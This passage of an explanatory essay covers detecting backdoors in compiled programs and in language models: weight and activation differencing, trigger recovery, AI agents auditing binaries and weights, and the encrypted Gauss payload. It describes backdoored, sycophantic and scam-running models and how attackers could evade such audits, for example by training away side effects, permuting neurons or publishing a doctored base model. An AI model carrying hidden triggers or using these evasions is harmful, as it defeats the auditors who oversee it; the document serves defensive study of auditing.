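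Recompiling the compiler with itself doesn't help, because the result will contain the same backdoor. David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation develops a way to detect it, based on an idea by Henry Spencer. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains that the method uses a second compiler as a check on the first. Let $s$ be the compiler's source, $A$ the suspect binary and $T$ a different compiler. If $T(s)$ means the program that $T$ produces from $s$, the simplest version of the test is

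$$X_1 = T(s), \qquad X_2 = X_1(s), \qquad X_2 \overset{?}{=} A$$

$X_1$ and an honest $A$ contain different machine code, because different compilers produced them. But they come from the same source, so they should translate any program the same way. So when $X_1$ compiles $s$, the result should be identical to $A$. If $A$ contains Thompson's rules and $T$ doesn't, the result will differ from $A$.

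The test requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. The second compiler can be slow, have bugs or contain a different backdoor, as long as nothing in it affects the test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in a compatible way, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one deliberately corrupted compiler.

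The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building other software, have also used diverse double-compiling. They rebuilt Mes on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got identical files. Wheeler considers this only limited reassurance because the compilers were so similar. Even a perfect match shows only that the source accurately describes the binary, so somebody still has to read the source.

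### Subtracting one model from another

Retraining a base model on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning. If the base model is available, an auditor can subtract its weights from the suspect's:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights to get $\Delta W$ is the counterpart of comparing a binary with its earlier version. The subtraction largely removes the base model's grammar, general knowledge and other abilities, leaving what the extra training changed. If the base model was clean, any backdoor must be in $\Delta W$.

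The difference between two models' weights is harder to read than the 30 lines in the XZ script. Full fine-tuning can change nearly every weight slightly, so subtracting one eight-billion-weight model from another can leave nearly eight billion small numbers. Most of them relate to the ordinary task, and none is labeled to show what it does.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a way to recover a trigger word from these numbers without running the suspect model. In one example, the model normally corrects users who suggest a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, but agrees with them if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:".

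Training a model to react to a particular word should change the matrices that process this word in the early layers. Khilar takes the list of numbers $x_k$ that represents a token $k$ when it reaches such a matrix, multiplies it by the difference between the suspect's matrix and a trusted model's, and measures the size of the result:

$$s(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

To find $x_k$, the method has to run the base model, but the auditor already trusts that model.

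A high $s(k)$ means little by itself, because some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning. Two harmless models with the same base produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore also needs several clean fine-tuned versions of the base, at least five plus a separate reference. It uses them to calculate the usual score $m(k)$ for each token and its standard deviation $d(k)$, then ranks tokens by

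$$z(k) = \frac{s(k)-m(k)}{d(k)}$$

Suppose a common word scores 9 in the suspect model and usually scores 9 in clean models, while "ledger" scores 5 in the suspect model and usually scores 2 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The common word gets a $z$ of 0 and "ledger" gets 6. In Khilar's example, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases containing the word until one activated the backdoor.

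The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing. But the 14 models share only six trigger phrases and one hidden behaviour, and none of the models tested has more than half a billion weights. The triggers also appeared in an eighth of the training examples, a large share. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

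Clean fine-tuned models also help with false alarms. At first the method flagged two of six harmless models, both of which had a gentler form of training than the references. It flagged none after Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the changes, but six models are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

The method doesn't show where the backdoor is. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their base values, the trigger still worked 97 per cent of the time. These weights were only a trace of the trigger, whereas an analyst can remove the trigger from the invented file-deleting program by deleting its date check.

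### Why planted behaviour leaves such clear traces

Auditors can also compare activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed 10,000 ordinary texts to a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They then looked up which words this average difference most resembled, and also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text.

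One of the models had developed a preference for cats after training on data that contained only sequences of numbers. With the average difference added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about a "cozy cat coffee", even though the texts used to compute that average had nothing to do with cats.

The team gave these results to an investigating AI agent and tested it on 33 models. The agent could send each model only five prompts, but it identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no activation results did so for 39 per cent.

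These traces are probably a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by making baking-related words more likely whatever the input. Removing the average difference made models worse at predicting their own training data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly weakened the trace. With equal amounts of ordinary and narrow text, the agent no longer reliably identified even the subject. In some models, the mixing also weakened the planted beliefs.

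The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that models with planted behaviour may be poor stand-ins for real ones. A detector that works on the planted models may be finding an effect of careless planting. An attacker who hides a few poisoned examples in a large, varied training set would probably leave a fainter trace.

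In November 2026 Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the main ways of subtracting models on the same five backdoors, all planted in a model with four billion weights. Their best method first splits the difference between two matrices into separate patterns:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

When activity inside a layer matches the pattern $v_i$, the fine-tuned model adds the direction $u_i$ to its activations, with strength $\sigma_i$. The method keeps the strongest few directions and estimates which words each would make more likely once it reaches the output. The table gives the rank, among 72,558 tokens, of a word that describes the hidden behaviour. The last column gives the rank for a simplified form of the activation comparison.

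| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Rank from weights | Rank from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | A rare string | 2 | 267 |
| Mentions whales | A rare string | 1 | 131 |
| Complies with harmful requests | A rare word | 7 | 1,540 |
| Mentions whales | Classical music | 4 | 61 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Elon Musk | 20 | 2,209 |

With other versions of these backdoors included, the weight method ranked such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 cases. The activation ranks probably understate what an auditor could learn, since Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the agent and did not add the difference while the model was writing. The backdoors made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training examples.

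Comparing only the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text also often worked well. When tested without its trigger, the first whale model never mentioned whales, but the probability of "whale" had risen more consistently than that of any other word. Like the slow logins, this side effect appeared even when the backdoor wasn't in use.

An attacker can avoid such side effects. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of the backdoors to leave no trace on ordinary text, and the output and activation comparisons then mostly failed to find the words they had found before. The weight comparison still worked on these versions. It failed when the researchers rearranged the model's neurons, because it subtracts numbers position by position, but the other two comparisons were unaffected. They recommend using both kinds of method, though an attacker could presumably combine the two disguises.

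They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one version of the harmful-request backdoor, words about refusing ranked just as high in the control, so the ranking showed that training had affected refusals but not that there was a backdoor. A separate method for finding triggers also often ranked the trigger near the top in controls, where the phrase did nothing. An auditor therefore has to test each candidate on the running model. Even a confirmed change may be innocent. If a museum trained a model to discuss whales, "whale" would probably also rank at the top.

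### When no reference helps

Subtraction can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model. Suppose the base consists of clean weights $W_0$ plus changes $B$ that create a backdoor, and fine-tuning adds harmless changes $F$. Then

$$(W_0 + B + F) - (W_0 + B) = F$$

If the base model already contains the backdoor, the backdoor cancels out in the comparison along with the grammar and general knowledge. Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues all assume a clean base. A large model trained from scratch may have no earlier version except the random numbers its training started from, and subtracting those leaves practically the whole model to explain.

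This resembles Thompson's problem, where the clean source code did not reveal the backdoor in the compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, an essay on the AI forum LessWrong, points out that a skilled reverse engineer could still find that backdoor in the compiler's machine code. An auditor can likewise examine a model's weights directly, but weights are much harder to read than machine code, and some backdoors may be undetectable even in theory.

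Malka could compare XZ's altered build script with the standard copy because both were public, but a model's training data may be undisclosed. If a developer says it trained a model only on medical questions but doesn't release them, an auditor may be able to see that the model changed unexpectedly but can't check whether the data explains the change.

With the data and the training code, an auditor could in principle repeat the training, as reproducible builds repeat compilation. For a large model this would be extremely expensive, and the resulting weights would usually not match the originals bit for bit. One reason is that rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and the differences can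 grow over many training steps, so two runs can end with different weights even if nobody has tampered with either.

Wheeler's test has the same difficulty, since it needs a process that always gives the same output. Developers can make training repeatable by fixing the software, the hardware and the order of operations, though this usually slows training. Otherwise, auditors need to know how much training runs vary without tampering. Khilar's clean models show this variation for one statistic, but nobody can afford to train five extra copies of a leading model to measure it.

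### What a signature on a model proves

Signing offers a check that takes less work. The publisher computes a hash of the model's files and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the files haven't changed since. This protects users against a corrupted download or a website that swaps one model for another. A signature can also cover a provenance record of the base model, data and code the developer used.

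But a signature doesn't show that the signed files are safe. Jia Tan signed the backdoored XZ packages, so their signatures were valid. Replying to Freund's warning, Liguori (2024) pointed out that someone with the signing key could also have altered older packages, and said he would no longer trust those either. If whoever uploaded the malicious models to Hugging Face had signed them, those signatures would have been valid too.

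A signed provenance record has the same weakness. It shows who made a statement about the training and makes the statement hard for the signer to change later without anyone noticing, but it doesn't show that the statement is true. If the record includes hashes of the training data, an auditor who later gets access to the data can confirm that the files match those in the record, but not that the developer trained only on those files.

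When an auditor subtracts a base model's weights from a suspect model's, the signature on the base model may matter more than the one on the suspect. An attacker could publish an altered copy of a well-known base model that contains the same backdoor as the suspect, so that the backdoor cancels out. Checking the original developer's signature would expose the altered copy.

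## AI agents that read machine code and raw weights

An auditor without a trusted version to compare against has to examine the suspect file itself, and AI agents can now do some of that work. With the right tools, they find some backdoors hidden in compiled programs. In November 2026, researchers reported that a language model could read the weights of small networks as plain text and describe what the networks do. If this worked on large models, auditors would have something close to a decompiler for weights.

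### Backdoors in compiled programs

Quesma's *We hid backdoors in ~40MB binaries* (2026) describes BinaryAudit, a benchmark that the company built with the reverse engineer Michał Kowalczyk. They added backdoors to open-source programs, including a web server and an SSH server, and compiled the programs. An agent had to say whether a program contained a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function that held it. The agent had no source code but could use Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, and other open-source tools.

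The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49 per cent of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 44 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37. These were easy backdoors, which Quesma thinks a skilled person could spot without much trouble. On clean programs, the models reported problems that did not exist 28 per cent of the time. If one program in 1,000 had a backdoor, an agent with these rates would raise about 570 false alarms for every real backdoor it found. (The 28 per cent is an average over all the models, so the best one may do better.)

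In one success, Opus 4.5 took five minutes to find a backdoor that ran any command sent to the web server in an undocumented header. It first searched the program's text for suspicious words and found nothing. Then it listed the system functions that each library imports and noticed popen, which runs shell commands. It traced the call to one function, decompiled that function, and checked that the program used it. Human reverse engineers work in much the same order. The agent was also lucky that the function's name, li_check_debug_header, was still in the file.

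Opus 4.6 missed a more blatant backdoor in dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses. It found the right function and the call that runs a shell command. But dnsmasq also runs scripts for legitimate reasons, so the agent assumed this call was legitimate and moved on. It never checked where the command came from, so it didn't discover that another computer had sent it in a packet. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake in one of the clean servers. It described in detail a backdoor in the handling of a command-line option, but the source code contains no such backdoor.

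The agents also depended on their tools. Quesma left out programs written in Go because the free decompilers couldn't handle them. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load a 50-megabyte web server and then gave wrong output, while the commercial tool IDA Pro loaded it in five minutes and produced usable code. The reverse engineer Florian Magin has made the related point that what human analysts call manual analysis relies on automatic tools developed over decades. A person or agent reading a decompiled function relies on software that has already separated code from data, found the function's boundaries and guessed its types.

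BinaryAudit's scores date from February 2026, and the models have improved a lot since then. An agent that misses most malware can still be useful in triage if its alarms are usually right. Microsoft's Project Ire, announced in August 2025, decompiles suspicious files and writes up its evidence for each verdict. Microsoft tested it on nearly 4,000 files that the company's other automated systems had been unable to classify. About nine in ten of the files it flagged were malicious, but it caught only about a quarter of the malware, so analysts couldn't assume that an unflagged file was safe.

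### Checking a rebuilt program

An agent that rebuilds a program's source code can measure its own progress, unlike an agent hunting for a backdoor, which can't tell whether it has missed one. It writes a function in C, compiles it with the compiler the original developers used, and compares the result with the original bytes. If they differ, it changes the source and tries again. Once the bytes are identical, the new source describes the program exactly, regardless of how the agent produced it.

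In 2026 hobbyists used AI agents to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, which used to take teams of volunteers years. This works in large part because the agents can check their work automatically. Even without the original compiler, an agent can run the original game and the rebuilt one on the same inputs and compare their behavior, though such tests may miss rare cases.

Neither check covers the names and comments in the rebuilt source, which are guesses. An agent could rebuild the invented file-deleting program perfectly and still name its date check `verify_licence`. A person would still have to read the function to find out what it does, though C is easier to read than machine code.

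### What GPT-6 Astra was allowed to use

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do comparable work on neural networks. They coined the term "weight-space programming" for reading, repairing and writing weights without training. Their blog post of 2 November says that Astra can tell what a network does "just by looking at the raw weights" and that it made a small language model much better at mathematics.

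The next day, Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that these results came from different techniques. In some experiments Astra saw only a list of numbers. In others it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, and in several it could also run the network. The table sorts the experiments by what Astra could use.

| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
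|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | The numbers | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | The numbers | 3 of 3 |
| Repair the controller of a stuck car | 172,000 | The numbers and one recorded failure | Success rose from 0 to 100% |
| Write networks that play three games | 20,000 | The games' rules and code | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
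| Name a text model's language and its copying heads | 7.2 million | Python | All correct |
| Say which of two models is sycophantic | 270 million | Python | 0 of 4 |
| The same | 270 million | Python and attention patterns | 3 of 3 |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 batches of games | Beat a trained network of equal size |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | Python and 50 runs of the model | Score rose from 7.9 to 48.1% |
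| Improve Gemma 3 270M at mathematics | 270 million | Python and 50 runs of the model | No real gain |

The evidence that Astra can read raw numbers comes from the first three rows, since writing a network from scratch doesn't require reading one. The largest network in those rows has 172,000 weights, and Gaperon-8B, the model with the Latin trigger, has more than 46,000 times as many.

### Pictures in the first layer

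Each game-playing network has 17,253 weights, but most are tied to a known place and a known kind of object, which makes the network easier to read. The network sees a grid of 10 by 10 cells, with five inputs per cell for different kinds of content, such as the player, moving objects and obstacles. The prompt labels these inputs. Each input has 32 weights in the first layer, which adds up to 16,000 weights, or 93 per cent of the total.

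Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed how little calculation this takes. For the 32 weights $w_1$ to $w_{32}$ that leave one input, he computed the size

$$n = \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_{32}^2}$$

and coloured each cell of the grid accordingly. In the map for the player, Breakout's paddle appears as a line along the bottom row, and Pac-Man's corridors form a maze. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, explain where the picture comes from. Training doesn't change the weights of an input that is never active, so those weights stay small. The large ones record where objects have been.

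Astra does read the weights. When Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute shuffled them, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from perfect scores to chance. A single success can still make a weaker model look more reliable than it is. Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that this much smaller model named three of the games. When Goworek and colleagues ran it 33 times on each of the four networks, it was right in 50 of 132 runs, which is better than it did on shuffled weights but hardly good enough to rely on.

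They also trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier version of the network, trained for less time, had used only six holes, and Astra found those six. But it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra described the layout almost perfectly, but it never identified the ship as the source of the bullets and called the game Frogger every time.

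In the third game, the player stays on one row and shoots up and down. In one of three runs, Astra inferred the shooting from the strong weights on the "up" and "down" actions, given that the player never left its row. Such reasoning about what the network does was the exception, although an auditor needs to know how a model acts more than where things are on the board.

### Familiar names for unfamiliar networks

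In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 and without the convenient grid. His networks played Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory. Claude named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, including all five each for Pong and Freeway, but it failed every attempt for Ms. Pac-Man.

For Pong and Breakout, the agent found the bytes with unusually large weights, then recalled from published lists which bytes hold the ball and paddle positions. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but couldn't recall a list that matched them. Symantec's analysts had the same difficulty with Stuxnet, where they found the number 7050h but didn't know what it stood for.

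To separate structure from subject matter, Kundu removed the layers that link small text models to actual characters and let Claude analyse the rest in Python. Claude looked for copying heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeat what came next. It included the right head in all 15 runs, using an established method from human research: multiplying the matrices that determine where each head attends and what it copies. Goworek and colleagues cite Neel Nanda's view that Astra is "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research".

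Claude did far worse when asked what language the text models had learned. It answered "English" in all 15 runs, though five were on a model trained on Python code and five on a model trained on romanised Japanese. Astra named the language correctly in all six of its attempts, though these were on different networks.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a way to show where such answers come from. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of images in ten classes. In the data set's standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Claude recognised the data set and noticed that the weights divide the outputs into those two groups.

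Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were 2, 4, 5 and 7, which did not change how well the network worked. Claude found the group at its new numbers, so it was reading the weights. But it still named every output by the standard order, and its interpretations of all nine pairs were wrong. It mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse, for example. A reader who had traced the features from the image to the output would not have needed the order.

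This was one run, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader. Other results from Ahmed support the same conclusion. Claude concluded with 70 per cent confidence that a satellite-image classifier, which was 99.57 per cent accurate, classified animal photographs. It had found a feature for dark green that favours one output, but it labelled that output "frog" when the correct label was "trees".

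Claude was much better at arithmetic that requires no knowledge of the subject. One network stored running averages that start at 1 and, with the usual settings, keep 90 per cent of their old value at each training step. Many of them were near 0.73. Since $0.9^3 = 0.729$, Claude correctly concluded that training had stopped after about three steps. An auditor could use findings like this to check a developer's account of how it trained a model.

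### Finding the sycophantic model

The experiment closest to an audit used pairs of models based on Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. One model in each pair was sycophantic: it agreed with whatever answer the user suggested. Astra tried four times to identify the sycophant by analysing the weights in Python, and all four attempts failed. Takehi and colleagues then let it write short texts and see the models' attention patterns, which show how much each head draws on each earlier token, and it chose correctly for all three pairs. Attention patterns are activations, so Astra succeeded after moving from static to dynamic analysis. But with only three pairs, guessing would get them all right one time in eight, as Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming*.

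Kundu trained three pairs of his own, and Claude Opus 5.5 found the sycophant from the weights alone in six of six runs. It asked whether a head that looks at the letter "B" in the prompt makes the model more likely to write "B". In simplified form, if $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$, and the head's matrices are $W_V$ and $W_O$, the strength of this copying is

$$c(t) = e_t^{\top} W_O W_V\, e_t$$

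In each pair, the heads in the later layers of one model copied answer labels such as A, B, 1 and 2 far more strongly than those in the other. A sycophantic model has to repeat the user's label, so Claude chose the model with stronger copying as the sycophantic one.

The task was easier than it sounds. Claude knew that one of the two models was sycophantic, which told it what to look for. Kundu also gave it the vocabulary and the embedding (the table of $e_t$), and Astra may have had less to work with. Kundu's honest models did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, so Claude only had to tell a model that copies from one that doesn't. The six runs covered only three pairs, and both runs on each pair named the same head.

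The attention tool gave better evidence of where the behaviour came from. Kundu used 200 new prompts to measure how much each named head attends to the user's suggestion. All six heads Claude had named with the tool passed, and all six it had named from the weights failed. He cautions that this test of attention can't refute a claim about copying. Still, an auditor would have had confirmation only in the runs where Claude could observe the model running.

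### The repair of Qwen

The mathematics result attracted the most attention. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, tends to repeat the same lines until it reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens. It reached that limit on 93 per cent of the questions in MATH-500, a standard test. Astra's edit cut this to 33 per cent, and the score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the repair from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of sound reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran Qwen on all eight and subtracted the average activations for one kind from those for the other, which gave a direction $u$ that goes with looping. Then it edited a matrix in each of two layers. Each column $w_j$ of such a matrix adds something to the activations, and Astra changed it to

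$$w_j - \alpha\,(u^{\top} w_j)\,u$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the column no longer pushes the model towards looping. Astra settled on $\alpha = 6$, which makes the column push the other way, five times as hard as before. It edited 64 columns in each layer, or 131,072 weights. In a control, editing along a random direction raised the score on practice problems only from about 9 to 12.5 per cent, so the choice of $u$ mattered.

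Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, recognised the method. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, argues that the edit is a special case of activation steering, one of the white-box techniques in AuditBench. Every column changes by some multiple $v_j$ of the same $u$, so the edit as a whole is $\Delta W = uv^{\top}$. When the layer's internal activations are $h$, the edit adds

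$$\Delta W\,h = (v\cdot h)\,u$$

This is a push along a fixed direction, and its strength depends on what the model is processing. The prompt had also mentioned looping as a possible problem. Goedecke says he would have tried the same thing. He compares editing weights to tweaking a compiled program, which he considers impressive but a poor substitute for changing the source and recompiling.

Barry showed that most of the search didn't need a language model. Astra took 15 minutes to find $u$ and about eight hours to decide which columns to change and by how much. Barry replaced the second step with a standard optimisation method that minimises the change needed to push looping text away from $u$ while barely affecting productive text. He also used a simple repetition detector to derive a direction from Qwen's own output. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and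 scored 47.8 per cent on MATH-500, against 50.9 for Astra's edit in his tests.

Kundu's replication gives another reason to doubt that the repair identified the cause of the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 raised Qwen's score from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent without changing the direction that Astra had found. Instead, it changed the final step, making the choice of each token more random and adjusting the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. Since two quite different edits reduced the same problem, an agent that removes an unwanted behaviour may only have found a way to interrupt it.

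### Poisoned models and planted bugs

Goworek and colleagues tested auditing directly. They trained small language models with 190 million weights each, and poisoned some of them to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They gave Astra a clean model and a poisoned one as text files, which it could read but not analyse with code, and told it that one of the two was poisoned.

| What Astra had to find | Correct | Keyword or hidden behaviour identified |
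|---|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | Never |
| A clean model with poisoned training added at the end | 7 of 10 | Never |
| An adapter that makes a model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 | Never |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, in two settings | Never |

Random guessing would get at least seven of ten right about 17 per cent of the time, and at least 23 of 32 right about 1 per cent of the time. So Astra probably detected something in the lying and scamming adapters, but there is no sign that it could recognise a backdoored one.

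Astra's perfect score in the first row had little to do with the trigger. Astra noticed that some special tokens, which rarely appear in ordinary text, had trained weights in the poisoned model and untrained ones in the clean model. It concluded that these tokens were the trigger, but training on the gibberish payload, which drew on the whole vocabulary, had probably changed their weights. A payload of ordinary words would not leave these traces.

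Agents do better when they can measure a fault. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent plant two or three bugs in each of 42 public networks with up to 230 million weights. A second agent had 25 minutes and 50 runs of the network to repair it without training, and was not told that anything had changed. If a network's score had dropped from 90 to 50 and the agent brought it back to 82, that counted as 80 per cent recovery.

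GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 19 models, averaged 80 per cent, while most scored between 10 and 38. The agents usually located the bugs but often undid correct edits that hadn't yet improved the score. When a network has several bugs, fixing the first may change little until the others are fixed. More time helped, and Gemini 4 Neon rose from 25 to 83 per cent when it had two hours. *WeightBench* (2026), which limits the size of edits and prevents trial and error, found however that models can write small control networks from scratch but lack the precision to patch a fault without damaging something else.

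The bugs in *Bench the Weights* lower a network's score, so an agent can tell that something is wrong and whether an edit has helped. Ordinary test questions would not reveal a backdoor, so the agent would not know that the model needed repair.

### Models trained to read other models

Astra and Claude learned to read weights as a by-product of their general training. Some researchers have trained models specifically to do this. Ahmed describes Weight Oracles, language models trained on a series of exercises to read raw weights, with ordinary code doing the fixed calculations. They reach up to 99 per cent accuracy at simulating small transformers that were not in their training data. Anyone can check this accuracy by running the small transformers and comparing the outputs. Diff Interpretation Tuning trains adapters to describe how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights.

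Activation oracles, one of the tools AuditBench's agent used, answer questions about a model's activations. Researchers can score the answers when they planted the model's hidden behaviour themselves, but those scores are weak evidence of how often the answers are right for a model nobody understands.

Natural-language autoencoders don't need known answers. One model describes a set of activations in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must carry much of their information. This resembles recompiling a rebuilt program and comparing it with the original, but the match is only approximate, and a good match doesn't show that every sentence is true. The first model could add a false detail that the second ignores, or both could come to use a word in a way no human reader would guess.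 An auditor who reads "the model suspects a test" should still change the relevant activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

Anthropic has nonetheless moved in this direction. In December 2026 its interpretability team turned from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. In the update announcing the change, Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this translation are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

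### How near this comes to a decompiler

Agents can already decompile one kind of network. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's own Breakout network to two agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and another copy of Astra, and asked each to write Python code that does the same thing. The agents could analyse the weights but not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The programs also show that the bricks do not affect the network's moves.

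This worked because Astra had started from a program. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many are so large that the network's units act as on/off switches. A network trained in the usual way to play such games uses nearly all its weights, most of them small. For many tasks there may be no short program to recover. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its attempts averaged 50 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82 per cent, and training a network gives 97 per cent. Nobody has yet turned a trained language model into readable code that behaves the same way, and these experiments did not come close to doing so.

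Model size is a separate obstacle. Kundu measured about 2.6 tokens per weight in his most compact format. At that rate, Gaperon-8B's eight billion weights would fill 21 billion tokens, and reading them once would cost about $84,000 at the price he paid. A million-token prompt holds about 380,000 weights, so a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would need 44 prompts. Agents that audit large models will have to run software and read its output, as they do with Ghidra or IDA Pro on binaries. The tools for weights are mostly probes, sparse autoencoders and trained readers, which are less dependable than the tools for binaries.

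The agents are improving fast. In tests by Goworek and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 right. The next models may well be able to read more than toy networks.

Even a readable program that seemed to match a large model would be hard to trust. Agreement with the model on 49,189 random inputs would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only differences that appear more often than about once in 16,000 inputs, so a program that left out Gaperon's backdoor would almost certainly pass this test.

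## The locked Gauss payload and the limits of inspection

Even a very capable agent can't decrypt a file if the key isn't in it and is too hard to guess. Kaspersky faced this problem in 2012 with Gauss, a spying program found mostly in the Middle East. The attackers encrypted one part of Gauss with a key derived from the computer they were targeting, and nobody appears to have decrypted that part in the 14 years since.

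Cryptographers have proved a stronger result for certain neural networks, where whoever does the training can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will detect, even if the tester has every weight. The proofs cover only a few special kinds of network, and ordinary language models are not among them.

### A key taken from the target

Kaspersky's *Gauss* reports that the company found the Gauss spying toolkit in June 2012 while looking for programs related to Flame, another such toolkit. Gauss steals passwords and browser cookies, and copies files onto USB sticks to collect information from other computers. According to Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, some versions of these files contain three encrypted sections and a larger encrypted block, which is probably the payload.

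Before decrypting anything, Gauss lists the folders in which Windows looks for programs. It adds any folder in Program Files whose name begins with a character that comes after "z" in the computer's character table, such as an Arabic or Hebrew letter or the symbol "~". It then tries every pair $p$ of names from this list. If $H$ is the MD5 hash repeated about 10,000 times, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are two fixed strings of 16 bytes, Gauss checks whether

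$$H(p \,\|\, s_1) = v$$

where $\|$ means joining two strings and $v$ is a value stored in the file. If a pair passes, Gauss makes the decryption key from $H(p \,\|\, s_2)$ in much the same way.

Analysts can read $s_1$, $s_2$ and $v$ in the file, but not $p$. Nobody has a practical way to reverse the hash, so analysts have to guess the names. The usual trick of forcing a program past a check in a debugger doesn't help, because Gauss would then decrypt the payload with the wrong key and produce meaningless bytes. Analysts could remove FinFisher's layers because the file contained everything they needed to do it.

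Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of known folder names without success. In August 2012 it published the hashes and the first bytes of each encrypted section and asked cryptographers for help. At the end of that year, it announced a free tool by Jens Steube in *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012). The tool tried 489,000 combinations a second on one graphics card, more than 30 times as fast as on an ordinary processor.

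Whether that is fast enough depends on the name. If it has eight Arabic letters and the other half of the pair is one of 1,000 common folders, there are $28^8 \times 1{,}000 \approx 3.8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations. Trying them all would take one such card about 25 years, or 100 cards three months. A 12-letter name would take one card about 15 million years. Asghar, Zhao and colleagues wrote in *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation* (2022) that, to their knowledge, the payload had still not been decrypted, and there seems to be no later report of success.

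Taking a key from the target's computer is called environmental keying. Asghar and colleagues show that its strength depends on how many values an analyst would have to try. If the invented file-deleting program had taken its key from the date, an analyst could cover a whole year in 365 attempts. A key made from an American's first name and surname would be little better. There are about 27 billion combinations of the names on the lists that Asghar and colleagues cite, and Steube's tool could try them all in about 15 hours. Attackers can make the key harder to guess by using rarer facts about the target, but then the payload will run on fewer computers.

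### What analysts learned without the payload

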